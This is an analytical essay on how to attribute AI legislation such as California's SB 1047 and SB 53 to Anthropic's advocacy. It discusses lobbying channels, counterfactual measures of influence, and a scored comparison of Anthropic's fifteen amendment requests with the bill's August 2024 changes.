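# Attributing AI legislation to one developer's advocacy

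## Background: the bills, the lobbies and the ways to influence a law

Companies that build artificial intelligence lobby on the laws that govern them, and people later disagree over who deserves credit for those laws. A company asks for a law or a change to a bill, and some months later a legislature enacts something similar. Admirers credit the company's advocacy, critics complain that the company wrote its own rules, and others hold that the legislature would have acted anyway. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, features in many of these disputes because it has publicly asked for regulation that much of its industry has fought.

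The disputes tend to conflate three questions: whether the company changed the odds that a law passed, whether it changed the law's content, and whether that change made the law stronger or weaker. The answers can differ, since a company might soften a bill that was going to pass anyway, or help a bill pass without changing its text.

### The laws in dispute

SB 1047 was a California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The protocol was a written plan for testing the models for catastrophic risks and guarding against them. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

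Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires serious safety incidents to be reported to the state and protects employee whistleblowers.

In Europe the dispute concerns a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Act, in force since 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet those duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil-society groups.

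### How a California bill becomes law

A California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and negotiates over its text. It usually also has sponsors, which in California are private organisations that champion the bill and often help to write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, all advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

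A bill goes first to the policy committees that handle its subject. Committee staff write an analysis before each hearing, and members can make their approval conditional on amendments. SB 1047 came before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 April 2024, passed the full Senate 32 to 1, and reached the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June.

A good deal of rewriting happens at this stage. The staff analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), quotes objections from the California Chamber of Commerce and sets out the committee's amendments. The bill exempted developers who certified that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but the Chamber complained that they had to certify before training the model, when there was nothing yet to test. Staff also called the arrangement confusing, and the committee abolished the exemption, so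 that every developer of a covered model would owe the bill's duties. The Chamber is very unlikely to have wanted that. It had also objected that developers would need to build a shutdown capability into models that other people had downloaded, and the committee limited the requirement to copies under the developer's own control. The Chamber's complaints therefore preceded two changes to the bill, one that added to developers' obligations and one that reduced them.

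The same analysis records that Wiener had agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure the bill's enforcement scheme and expand its whistleblower protections. Enforcement was therefore already up for revision in June 2024, a month before Anthropic sent its requests.

A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee of each house. The committee places the more expensive bills on its "suspense file" and decides them in a single rapid hearing, without testimony. It can pass, amend or hold a bill, and a held bill usually dies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, lists two related AI bills that ended this way: a 2019 proposal for a working group on business uses of AI, and a 2023 proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence. Because members debate so little in public, there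 is little record of who wanted an amendment made in Appropriations.

A bill then goes to a floor vote in each house, where it ordinarily needs a majority of all members (21 senators and 41 Assembly members). If the second house has amended the bill, the first must agree to the new text. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto, though the Legislature has not done so for decades. The text is final by the time a bill reaches the governor, so advocacy at that stage can be credited only with changing the odds of enactment.

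### Position letters

Organisations state their positions on a bill in letters to its author and the committees, and staff list those positions at the end of each analysis. In June 2024, staff used four headings for SB 1047: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. "Support if amended" means that an organisation will back the bill if stated changes are made, and "oppose unless amended" means that it will oppose the bill until they are. That June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Oakland Privacy took the position "support if amended", and BSA, a trade association for software companies, took "oppose unless amended". Anthropic wrote in July with the position "support if amended".

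In April, the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded nine organisations opposed to the bill. By June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19, plus two more that would oppose the bill unless it changed. Neither committee listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta under their own names as supporters or opponents.

A letter is unusually good evidence for assigning credit because it records the exact wording of a request and its date. But it covers only what the sender chose to put in writing. A phone call to the bill author's staff may have mattered more and left no record.

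### The other lobbies

SB 1047 had the support of groups worried about catastrophic risk, some small AI firms and investors, and parts of organised labour, including the state council of the Service Employees International Union. Among prominent academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, spoke for the bill, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spoke against it.

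Most of the formal opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of them, argued that vague duties and heavy penalties would make AI too risky a business in California. The Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, objected instead that the bill would entrench the largest developers. A trade association's letter reveals little about which members pushed for it, so a developer can lobby through an association without its role becoming public.

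Rival developers OpenAI, Google and Meta all publicly criticised or opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, feared being held liable for what strangers did with their work. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Any account that credits one company with the outcome has to cover what all these others contributed.

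### How a developer can act

Direct lobbying, in which staff or hired lobbyists meet legislators and officials, is the easiest channel to count. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, and more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its spending rose again in the next quarter. The federal figures in the table cover July to September 2026. Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The state figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

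| Company | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | California lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | at least $4.6 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | – |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | over $155,000 |
| Google | – | over $3.5 million |

These sums are only roughly comparable. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined total of $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the three figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a definition in the tax code, while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. A combined total also does not represent spending on a common cause, since POGO notes that some of these companies favour more oversight than others.

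A larger difficulty is that disclosures do not connect spending to results. In its federal filing for January to March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million as a single sum. It named seven lobbyists and a long list of subjects, from export controls and defence procurement to children's online safety and the federal budget, but did not say how much it spent on each subject or what it wanted. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, declared spending does not establish that any public decision changed, and listing a subject does not show whether the company supported or opposed a given provision.

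California's figures have the same problem. From July to September 2024, SB 1047's final months, Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in the state, its highest quarterly figure there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news outlets, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on each bill. CalMatters found that Anthropic first reported state lobbying expenses in 2025, so the spending figures don't show its dealings over SB 1047 the year before. Mother Jones counted at least $90,000 over a year in later California lobbying by Anthropic on a separate issue, policies to promote data-centre construction.

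Political donations influence laws less directly, by helping friendly candidates or by changing what voters and legislators care about. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a tax-exempt advocacy group. Anthropic (2026) tied the gift to policies that included transparency from developers and opposition to federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Reuters reported that the group supports two political action committees that give money to candidates. The restriction limits how the group can spend Anthropic's money, but the gifts may free other donors' money for campaigns.

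Anthropic was a large donor to Public First Action but far from the only one. The group claimed to have raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was about a quarter of the total at that date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to the wider Public First network, according to election records cited in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

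Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The backers of Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. In February 2026, the super PAC planned to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put its spending at $54 million or more, and Public First's at over $63 million by that group's own count.

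Results were not proportional to spending. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a primary there even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Spending totals may also understate the influence of money, because a group can sway legislators with money it hasn't spent. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators who see a large war chest worry about facing it in a future election. A federal bill must pass both houses of Congress and escape a veto, so, as NDTV Profit observes, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill more easily than an advocate can pass one.

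These donations cannot have affected the outcome of either California bill, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 before Anthropic first donated. Public First later helped Wiener win a seat in Congress, which may matter for federal law.

The remaining channels cost little and barely appear in financial disclosures. A company can publicly endorse a bill, as Anthropic did with SB 53 shortly before the final votes. Undecided legislators can cite an endorsement from a company the bill would regulate when opponents claim that compliance is impossible. A company can also draft legislation itself, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it offered Congress a draft federal bill.

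Finally, a law can be modeled on a developer's existing practice. Anthropic published a policy for testing its models for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar one in December, both before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener described the bill's duties as "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers", without naming any company. If his description is right, some developers helped shape the bill before any of them sent a letter about it, perhaps without intending to.

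## What it means for one developer to have influenced a law

A claim that a company influenced a law is a claim about causes. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, uses the political scientist Jack Nagel's definition, under which an actor has influence if what it wants to happen is a cause of what does happen. This definition can cover a company that never contacts a legislator. In Dür's example, officials probably consider how farm lobbies will react before proposing any reform of European farm policy, so the lobbies' wishes can shape a proposal without any lobbying.

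For disputes over advocacy, a narrower definition of influence is more useful: the difference between the actual outcome and what would have happened without the company's advocacy. The political theorist Brian Barry similarly defined power as the ability to change outcomes "from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction one wants. According to *Power and luck* (2012), Barry was trying to distinguish power from luck, where an actor gets what it wants without having caused it.

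### Activity, access, agreement and credit

Suppose a developer writes to a committee asking it to delete an audit requirement from a bill. Its lobbyist meets with staff for the bill's author, the author deletes the requirement a week later, and a newspaper credits the developer. But a month before the developer wrote, the author had privately promised the governor's office to drop the audits. The developer was active, had access, got the outcome it asked for and received public credit, but it did not influence that provision.

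Dür warns against inferring influence from the amount of lobbying. He cites an American project covering 98 policy issues, in which a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success. Groups also lobby for reasons other than changing policy, such as attracting new members or satisfying existing ones. A developer might similarly publish a letter partly to reassure its staff or customers.

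Access is necessary for some kinds of lobbying, but it doesn't guarantee influence. In *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, Dür and De Bièvre (2008) describe their research on environmental, labour and development groups that had gained a place in EU trade policymaking. They expected these groups to have little effect on policy because they had few resources that officials needed. A survey and two case studies, on trade agreements with developing countries and on access to medicines, largely confirmed this.

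A match between a request and an outcome, which researchers call preference attainment, does not show what caused the match. It is also hard to measure, because lobbyists may ask for more than they expect to get. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) promised to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made all of its proposed amendments, and said that it might or might not do so if they made only some. A month later, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that lawmakers had adopted many of the amendments and left out many others, but that the bill's benefits still "likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic had evidently asked for more in July than the minimum it would accept.

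Public credit is even weaker evidence. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) attributed Anthropic's support to revisions the company had "helped to influence". That may be true, but a news report of this kind mainly shows that a company has a reputation for influence, unless the reporter knows why the legislators made the changes.

### What would have happened otherwise

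The definition compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the company had behaved differently, so it has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what the company would have done instead. At least four alternatives are plausible, and the answer depends on which one is used.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to lawmakers asking them to remove the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that SB 1047 would have created to write guidance for developers. By late August they had removed it and given some of its powers to an existing agency. To find Anthropic's effect, one has to compare this result with how the bill would have developed without the letter, not with the July text. In June, California Assembly staff had already set out amendments that would place the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Lawmakers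 were already reorganising the office, though moving it under a board is a much smaller change than abolishing it.

Anthropic might instead have opposed the bill, as several of its rivals did. Compared with opposition, Amodei's cautious letter to Newsom gave the bill's supporters a developer to cite and deprived its opponents of one. Opposition was conceivable, since Anthropic had said in July that it would not support the bill as it stood. But refusing to support a bill falls short of campaigning against it, and nobody outside the company can say how likely such a campaign was.

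A third possibility is that the company would have followed its trade association. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly, staff listed Anthropic as a supporter, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. Anthropic's endorsement looks more consequential when compared with their position than with silence. The gap was wider for SB 1047, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the day after Amodei wrote to him. However, an association's position is a realistic alternative only for a company that belongs to it or would otherwise have deferred to it.

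A developer that belongs to a trade association can also lend support to the association's position by staying silent. In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The association had urged Congress to remove from the annual defence bill three bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, all of which Anthropic supported. The association described its position as the broad consensus of its members. If Anthropic had stayed and said nothing, its membership would have made that claim somewhat more credible.

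Finally, Anthropic might never have existed. This comparison captures the most potential influence because it removes much more than Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic described its policy for managing catastrophic risk as the first in the industry, and wrote that the protocols SB 1047 required were "broadly similar in spirit" to it and to policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic. Without Anthropic, other companies might have adopted such policies later or written them differently, and Wiener might have had a different model to draw on. But Anthropic's researchers would presumably have worked elsewhere, perhaps advocating much the same things. Evidence can do less to settle this comparison than the others.

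People who argue about Anthropic's influence often don't say what they think would have happened without it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). If he meant that states would have regulated much less had Anthropic stayed silent, SB 1047 doesn't fit that claim well, because Wiener and three advocacy groups were promoting the bill months before Anthropic wrote its letter. If he meant that states would have regulated less had Anthropic never existed, the claim is harder to refute or support. Sacks also accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to serve its own interests, and repeated the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That accusation is about who benefits from the rules, so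 it could be false even if Anthropic had a lot of influence.

The right alternative to compare against depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to send a letter should compare sending it with staying silent. Someone asking whether Anthropic behaves better than a typical developer might compare its position with the trade association's. For judging advocacy, silence is usually the best comparison, because it removes the advocacy and changes nothing else about the company.

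### Passage, content, timing and enforcement

Advocacy can affect whether and when a law passes, what it contains, and how the state later enforces it. An endorsement just before a final vote can affect passage but is usually too late to change the text. A request for amendments can change the text and may also change the odds of passage.

Effects on timing are easier to overlook. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. If a lobby helped defeat the first bill and then helped pass the second, its advocacy delayed regulation by about a year. Comparing SB 53 with no law at all would not reveal that delay. Some requests are also about timing. Amodei told Newsom that detailed rules could make more sense once the industry had established best practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Someone persuaded by this would weaken the bill in 2024 but might favour a stricter law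 later.

The same legal text can impose very different burdens depending on how officials enforce it. Dür and De Bièvre count either the official policy or its implementation as the outcome lobbyists try to influence. In August 2024 Amodei thought that SB 1047's mandatory audits could work well, but could also distract from the core safety issues if the state implemented them badly. He also noted that the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and urged the state to avoid overreach if the bill became law. Officials who followed this advice would have enforced the same law more lightly, but the bill was vetoed.

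### Weighing the odds of passage against the text

A developer's advocacy can improve a bill's chance of passing while weakening its content. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from provisions outside what it called the bill's "safety core", and that removing them could broaden support. To someone who valued those provisions, removing them would mean accepting a weaker law in return for a better chance of getting one.

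The trade can be expressed as a formula. Let p be the chance that the bill becomes law and v the value of its text if it does, on a scale where having no law is worth 0. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the advocacy and 0 for the world without it. The expected effect of the advocacy is then:

p₁·v₁ − p₀·v₀

Suppose, for illustration, that the original bill has a 50% chance of enactment and a value of 1, so p₀ = 0.5 and v₀ = 1. The advocacy raises the chance to 70% but weakens the text. It helps overall only if 0.7 × v₁ is greater than 0.5, so the amended text must keep more than about 0.71 of the original value. If it keeps 0.6, the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.42. If it keeps 0.8, the expected value rises to 0.56, because the higher chance of enactment adds 0.2 and the weaker text subtracts 0.14.

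A different assumption about what the company would otherwise have done can reverse the result. Suppose the company would have opposed the bill, and its opposition would have cut the chance of enactment to 30% without changing the text.

| Value of the amended text | Expected effect compared with silence (p₀ = 0.5) | Expected effect compared with opposition (p₀ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
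| 0.8 | +0.06 | +0.26 |

With the weaker text, a critic could correctly say that the company did harm and an admirer that it did good, even if they agreed on every fact, because each would be comparing the text with a different alternative.

The formula also assumes that a failed bill is worth nothing. Researchers use the term "reversion point" for the policy that remains in force if no new one passes. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), which compared measures of lobbying success using simulations and data on EU lobbying, found that assessments differed depending on whether they included a reversion point. In California, failure in 2024 led to another bill in 2025, so a value of zero may be too low. If the prospect of a later law makes failure worth 0.4, the original bill has an expected value of 0.70 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4). The amended bill, with a value of 0.8 if it passes, has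 an expected value of 0.68 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4), which makes the advocacy look slightly harmful instead of slightly beneficial.

People will also disagree about v. Amodei thought the amendments had substantially improved SB 1047, so for him the amended text had a higher value than the original and there was no loss of value to make up for. For someone who thought even the amended bill was harmful, v₁ was negative, and anything that made its enactment more likely did harm.

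### Expected and realised effects

The formula gives the effect one could expect before knowing whether the bill would become law, which can be quite different from the actual effect. SB 1047 never became law, so its amendments never changed any developer's legal duties. Anthropic's advocacy may still have been worthwhile, depending on what effect it could have expected at the time.

Even though we know about the veto, the advocacy's realised effect still depends on what would have happened without it. If Newsom would also have vetoed the original bill, the advocacy made no direct difference to the law. If he would have signed the original, the advocacy prevented California from getting a law, though this seems unlikely given that he rejected a narrower version. The advocacy may also have had indirect effects. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said that it had carefully considered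 the lessons of SB 1047, and lawmakers may have drawn lessons from the amendments too.

If the bill had been signed, a similar uncertainty would have remained. In the illustrative case where the amended text is worth 0.8, the advocacy causes a loss of 0.2 if the bill would have become law anyway and a gain of 0.8 if it would otherwise have failed. Assuming that the advocacy never turns a success into a failure, five out of every seven enactments would have happened without it. Advocacy with a positive expected effect would therefore usually turn out to have weakened a law that would have passed anyway.

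### Why influence is hard to measure

Dür identifies three obstacles to measuring influence, one of which is that businesses can exert it in several ways. Besides lobbying, public campaigns and election spending, they have what political scientists call structural power, which comes from officials' concern about where companies will invest. Anthropic mentioned in its July letter that it employed hundreds of people in California. It didn't threaten to leave, but legislators can worry about jobs without a threat. A study that examines only letters and meetings will miss this kind of influence.

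Another obstacle is counteractive lobbying, in which one lobby tries to cancel the effect of another. A group that fails to improve a bill may still have prevented something worse, so it can have had considerable influence even if the text didn't change. Conversely, a group's influence can be overstated when others are pushing the same way. Axios reported that the three export bills Anthropic supported had substantial bipartisan support in a House committee and the backing of two conservative groups, Heritage Action and American Compass. If Congress enacts the bills, Anthropic will have got what it wanted, but it may have contributed little. Attribution is even harder when several lobbies would each have been enough on their own.

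The remaining obstacle is that groups can influence a law at different stages, from setting the agenda to implementing the law. Dür gives the example of interest groups that shape a European directive before the Commission publishes its proposal, and so have nothing left to lobby for afterwards. A researcher who saw the directive pass with hardly any lobbying could wrongly conclude that the groups were ineffective. A study of SB 1047 that began with the position letters would likewise miss any effect that developers' existing safety policies had on the bill.

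The political scientist David Lowery, in *Lobbying Influence* (2013), doubted whether researchers could measure influence at all. Scholars disagree about what the term means, their methods measure it poorly, and their studies often find little of it where the public assumes there is a lot. Such a finding could mean that the lobbying had little effect or that the study failed to detect it.

An example in Dür's article partly supports Lowery's complaint about meaning. A case study of an oil companies' forum found that it had blocked a European compensation fund for oil pollution and had moved decisions to the international level, as it wanted. The study nevertheless concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because its influence touched only technical questions. Dür accepted these events but argued that a group which achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

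Dür, writing five years before Lowery, was more optimistic about measurement in general. He concluded that the difficulty "should not be exaggerated", since establishing influence is much like establishing any other cause. He pointed out that the methods err in different directions. Process tracing, which looks for evidence of each step between a request and an outcome, tends to underestimate influence because some steps leave no record. Preference attainment tends to overestimate it because it counts coincidences as influence. Combining the two may correct some of the error, and Dür also called for data on many more issues. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, set out statistical methods for dealing with the problem of causation.

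Only part of this optimism carries over to a single developer. A study of one bill can't rely on errors cancelling out, as they do across hundreds of issues, and a company that has lobbied prominently on only a few issues provides little data for statistical methods. But a researcher studying one bill can learn about nearly all the forces that acted on it. Halpin and Fraussen (2017) agree with earlier scholars that influence is best assessed issue by issue. Lowery's doubts are therefore most serious for sweeping claims, such as that Anthropic is responsible for state AI regulation. They are less serious for a narrow question with a stated alternative, such as whether lawmakers would have kept the Frontier Model Division in August 2024 if Anthropic had never sent its letter.

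## SB 1047: comparing what was asked with what changed

Preference attainment is easiest to measure when an actor has put its requests in writing and lawmakers change the text soon afterwards, as happened with SB 1047. In its letter of 23 July 2024 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) proposed 15 changes, and Wiener's amendments of 15 August altered many of the same provisions. Comparing the requests with the amendments gives a fair idea of how much Anthropic got of what it wanted. Checking who else made the same requests then narrows down the changes for which Anthropic could plausibly take credit.

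### Distances on a scale

The basic method places three points on a scale: the starting text (s), the text an actor prefers (a) and the outcome (o). Preference attainment is the share of the original distance that the outcome closed:

attainment = (|s − a| − |o − a|) ÷ |s − a|

A score of 1 means the actor got exactly what it asked for, and 0 means the outcome was no closer to its wishes than the starting text. A negative score means the outcome was further away.

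Suppose a scale of strictness puts no law at 0, Anthropic's preferred version of SB 1047 at 4, the amended bill at 7 and the July version at 10. Anthropic's distance from the bill falls from 6 to 3, so it scores 50%. A trade association that wants no law scores 30%, even if it never lobbied, because its distance falls from 10 to 7. An advocacy group that liked the July bill as it was is worse off after any amendment, but it has no score because its distance started at zero and the formula would divide by zero.

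The scores change if the starting point is the absence of a law, which is a reasonable choice when a bill might fail. The advocacy group goes from loser to biggest winner, even though the bill and everyone's wishes are the same. It scores 70%, because the outcome is 3 points from what it wanted, compared with 10 points without a law. Anthropic scores 25%, because the outcome is 3 points from what it wanted, compared with 4. The trade association started with exactly what it wanted and loses 7 points.

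The bill's reversion point, meaning the outcome if it fails, is no law. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* found that different ways of including a reversion point gave largely similar results, so the important decision is whether to include one.

The result also depends on which version of the bill the comparison starts from. As introduced, SB 1047 also covered models below its computing threshold if developers could expect them to perform as well as models above it. Critics feared that this would eventually cover much smaller models. Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million cost floor, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. A comparison that starts in July omits this concession and makes the early critics look less successful than they were.

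Audits show the opposite effect. In early June the bill provided only for an optional scheme to accredit auditors. The Assembly's privacy committee then made yearly audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text moved the start date to 2026. The final text gave developers two years less to prepare than the July version did, but it imposed a new obligation compared with the early June version.

The comparison for Anthropic's letter should start with the 3 July version, the text Anthropic was responding to. The end point also needs care, because LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August, so lawmakers changed the bill again on the floor after the committee's amendments.

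### The fifteen requests

The July bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's own policy, but applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities".

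The letter proposed to rely on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it, and they would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic contrasted developers with laptop manufacturers. A court would not blame a manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that. A developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to try.

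Six of the 15 requests were main changes, and the letter listed the other nine as minor. The table compares them with the amendments of 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes those amendments. The results also draw on the bill's text in the July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and in the final version that the California Legislature (2024) passed at the end of August. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned.

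| Anthropic's request | Amended bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Main changes** | | |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, unpublished or unimplemented protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Main civil penalty only after harm or at imminent risk; injunctions still possible for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in whether a developer took "reasonable care" | One of four factors that are "relevant but not conclusive" | Adopted |
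| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | No Division, but the agency can move the computing threshold either way, issue guidance and regulate auditors | Partly adopted |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Adopted |
| Delete the customer checks by cloud providers | Customer checks still required | Not adopted |
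| Limit whistleblower protections to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Protections still cover other breaches and unreasonable risks of critical harm | Not adopted |
| **Minor changes** | | |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test descriptions | Detail for replicating tests due before use or release instead of before training | Partly adopted |
| Remove wording that could prevent outside testing of an untested model | Exception for use solely in training or reasonable evaluation | Adopted |
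| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Ordinary statement of compliance in place of certification under penalty of perjury | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all category | No such exclusion; catch-all category still present | Not adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing with the Division | Redacted protocol public, with a copy to the Attorney General; full copy kept for the model's period of use plus five years | Adopted |
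| Remove contractors and subcontractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered, but free to use the developer's internal reporting process | Partly adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, on top of the existing computing threshold | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of weights as a remedy with secure storage of a few copies | Deletion no longer named as a remedy; no mention of secure storage | Partly adopted |
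| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | Not adopted |

The label "partly adopted" for enforcement doesn't show that the amended bill differed from Anthropic's position in both directions. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm if a developer failed to publish its protocol. Under the amended bill, a developer that published nothing would have faced the main civil penalty only if its failure caused harm or an imminent risk, so the amendments limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. But they limited injunctions less than it had asked, because the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred.

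Anthropic's request to eliminate the Frontier Model Division is also hard to classify. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding a new office would count it as adopted. But Anthropic made the request because it distrusted state officials' ability to set technical standards, and the amendments gave three of the Division's functions to the Government Operations Agency. In its letter, Anthropic proposed letting the agency raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The final text also allowed the agency to lower the computing threshold, though its Board of Frontier Models would have to approve and the $100 million cost floor would stay.

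Anthropic clearly succeeded on "reasonable care", but the bill already included part of what it wanted. The June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reproduced, required the Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill. In doing so, the Division had to consider how rigorous a developer's protocol was and whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of comparable developers. The final text dropped the Division but used the same three adjectives in its own list of factors. The protocol's quality was therefore already a consideration, and the change Anthropic requested made it more prominent and more certain to count in court.

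On fine-tuning, a small difference in wording between Anthropic's request and the amended bill could have a large effect. The bill covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million, so 10% of the cost would always be more than $10 million, and Anthropic's formula amounted to a 10% rule. Under that rule, another company could have spent up to $100 million fine-tuning a $1 billion model without becoming responsible for the result. Under the amended bill, it could have become responsible after spending just over $10 million, if it also passed the computing threshold.

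The July bill required a developer to assess a model's dangers before using it, and Anthropic pointed out that this could be read as preventing anyone outside the company from testing the model first. The final text exempted use that was exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. Calvin's summary does not mention the exception for evaluation, which can be found only by comparing the July and final texts. Lawmakers may have added it in the floor amendments of 22 August, a month after Anthropic's letter.

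### Scoring the result

Lawmakers adopted five of Anthropic's 15 requests, partly adopted six and did not adopt four. If a partly adopted request counts as half, the score is 8 out of 15, or 53%. The next table shows how the score changes with the credit given for partial adoption and the weight given to each request.

| Weighting | Partial adoption counts as 0 | Counts as ½ | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
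| All 15 requests count equally | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| Each main change counts three times as much as a minor one | 33% | 52% | 70% |
| Only the main changes on enforcement, reasonable care and the Division count | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Giving the main changes three times the weight makes almost no difference to the score, because Anthropic did about as well on them as on the minor ones. The score depends more on which main changes are counted. The three in the last row carried out the letter's deterrence plan, and Anthropic scored 67% on them if partial adoption counts as half. The other three concerned pricing, customer checks and whistleblowers, and Anthropic scored 33% on them because it got only the pricing change.

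Weighting the requests by Anthropic's own priorities supports the higher figure. Anthropic described shared liability after a catastrophe as the core of its proposal, and the amended bill came closest to its request on that point. A company that mostly sold cloud computing might have sent the same letter and been disappointed, because the amended bill would still have required it to check its customers. Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the result can therefore make the same letter look highly successful or only modestly so.

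The credit given for partial adoption matters even more. With equal weights, it can move the score from 33% to 73% even when everyone agrees on the facts. That range is too wide to rank Anthropic against another lobby unless someone has classified both lobbies' requests by the same rules.

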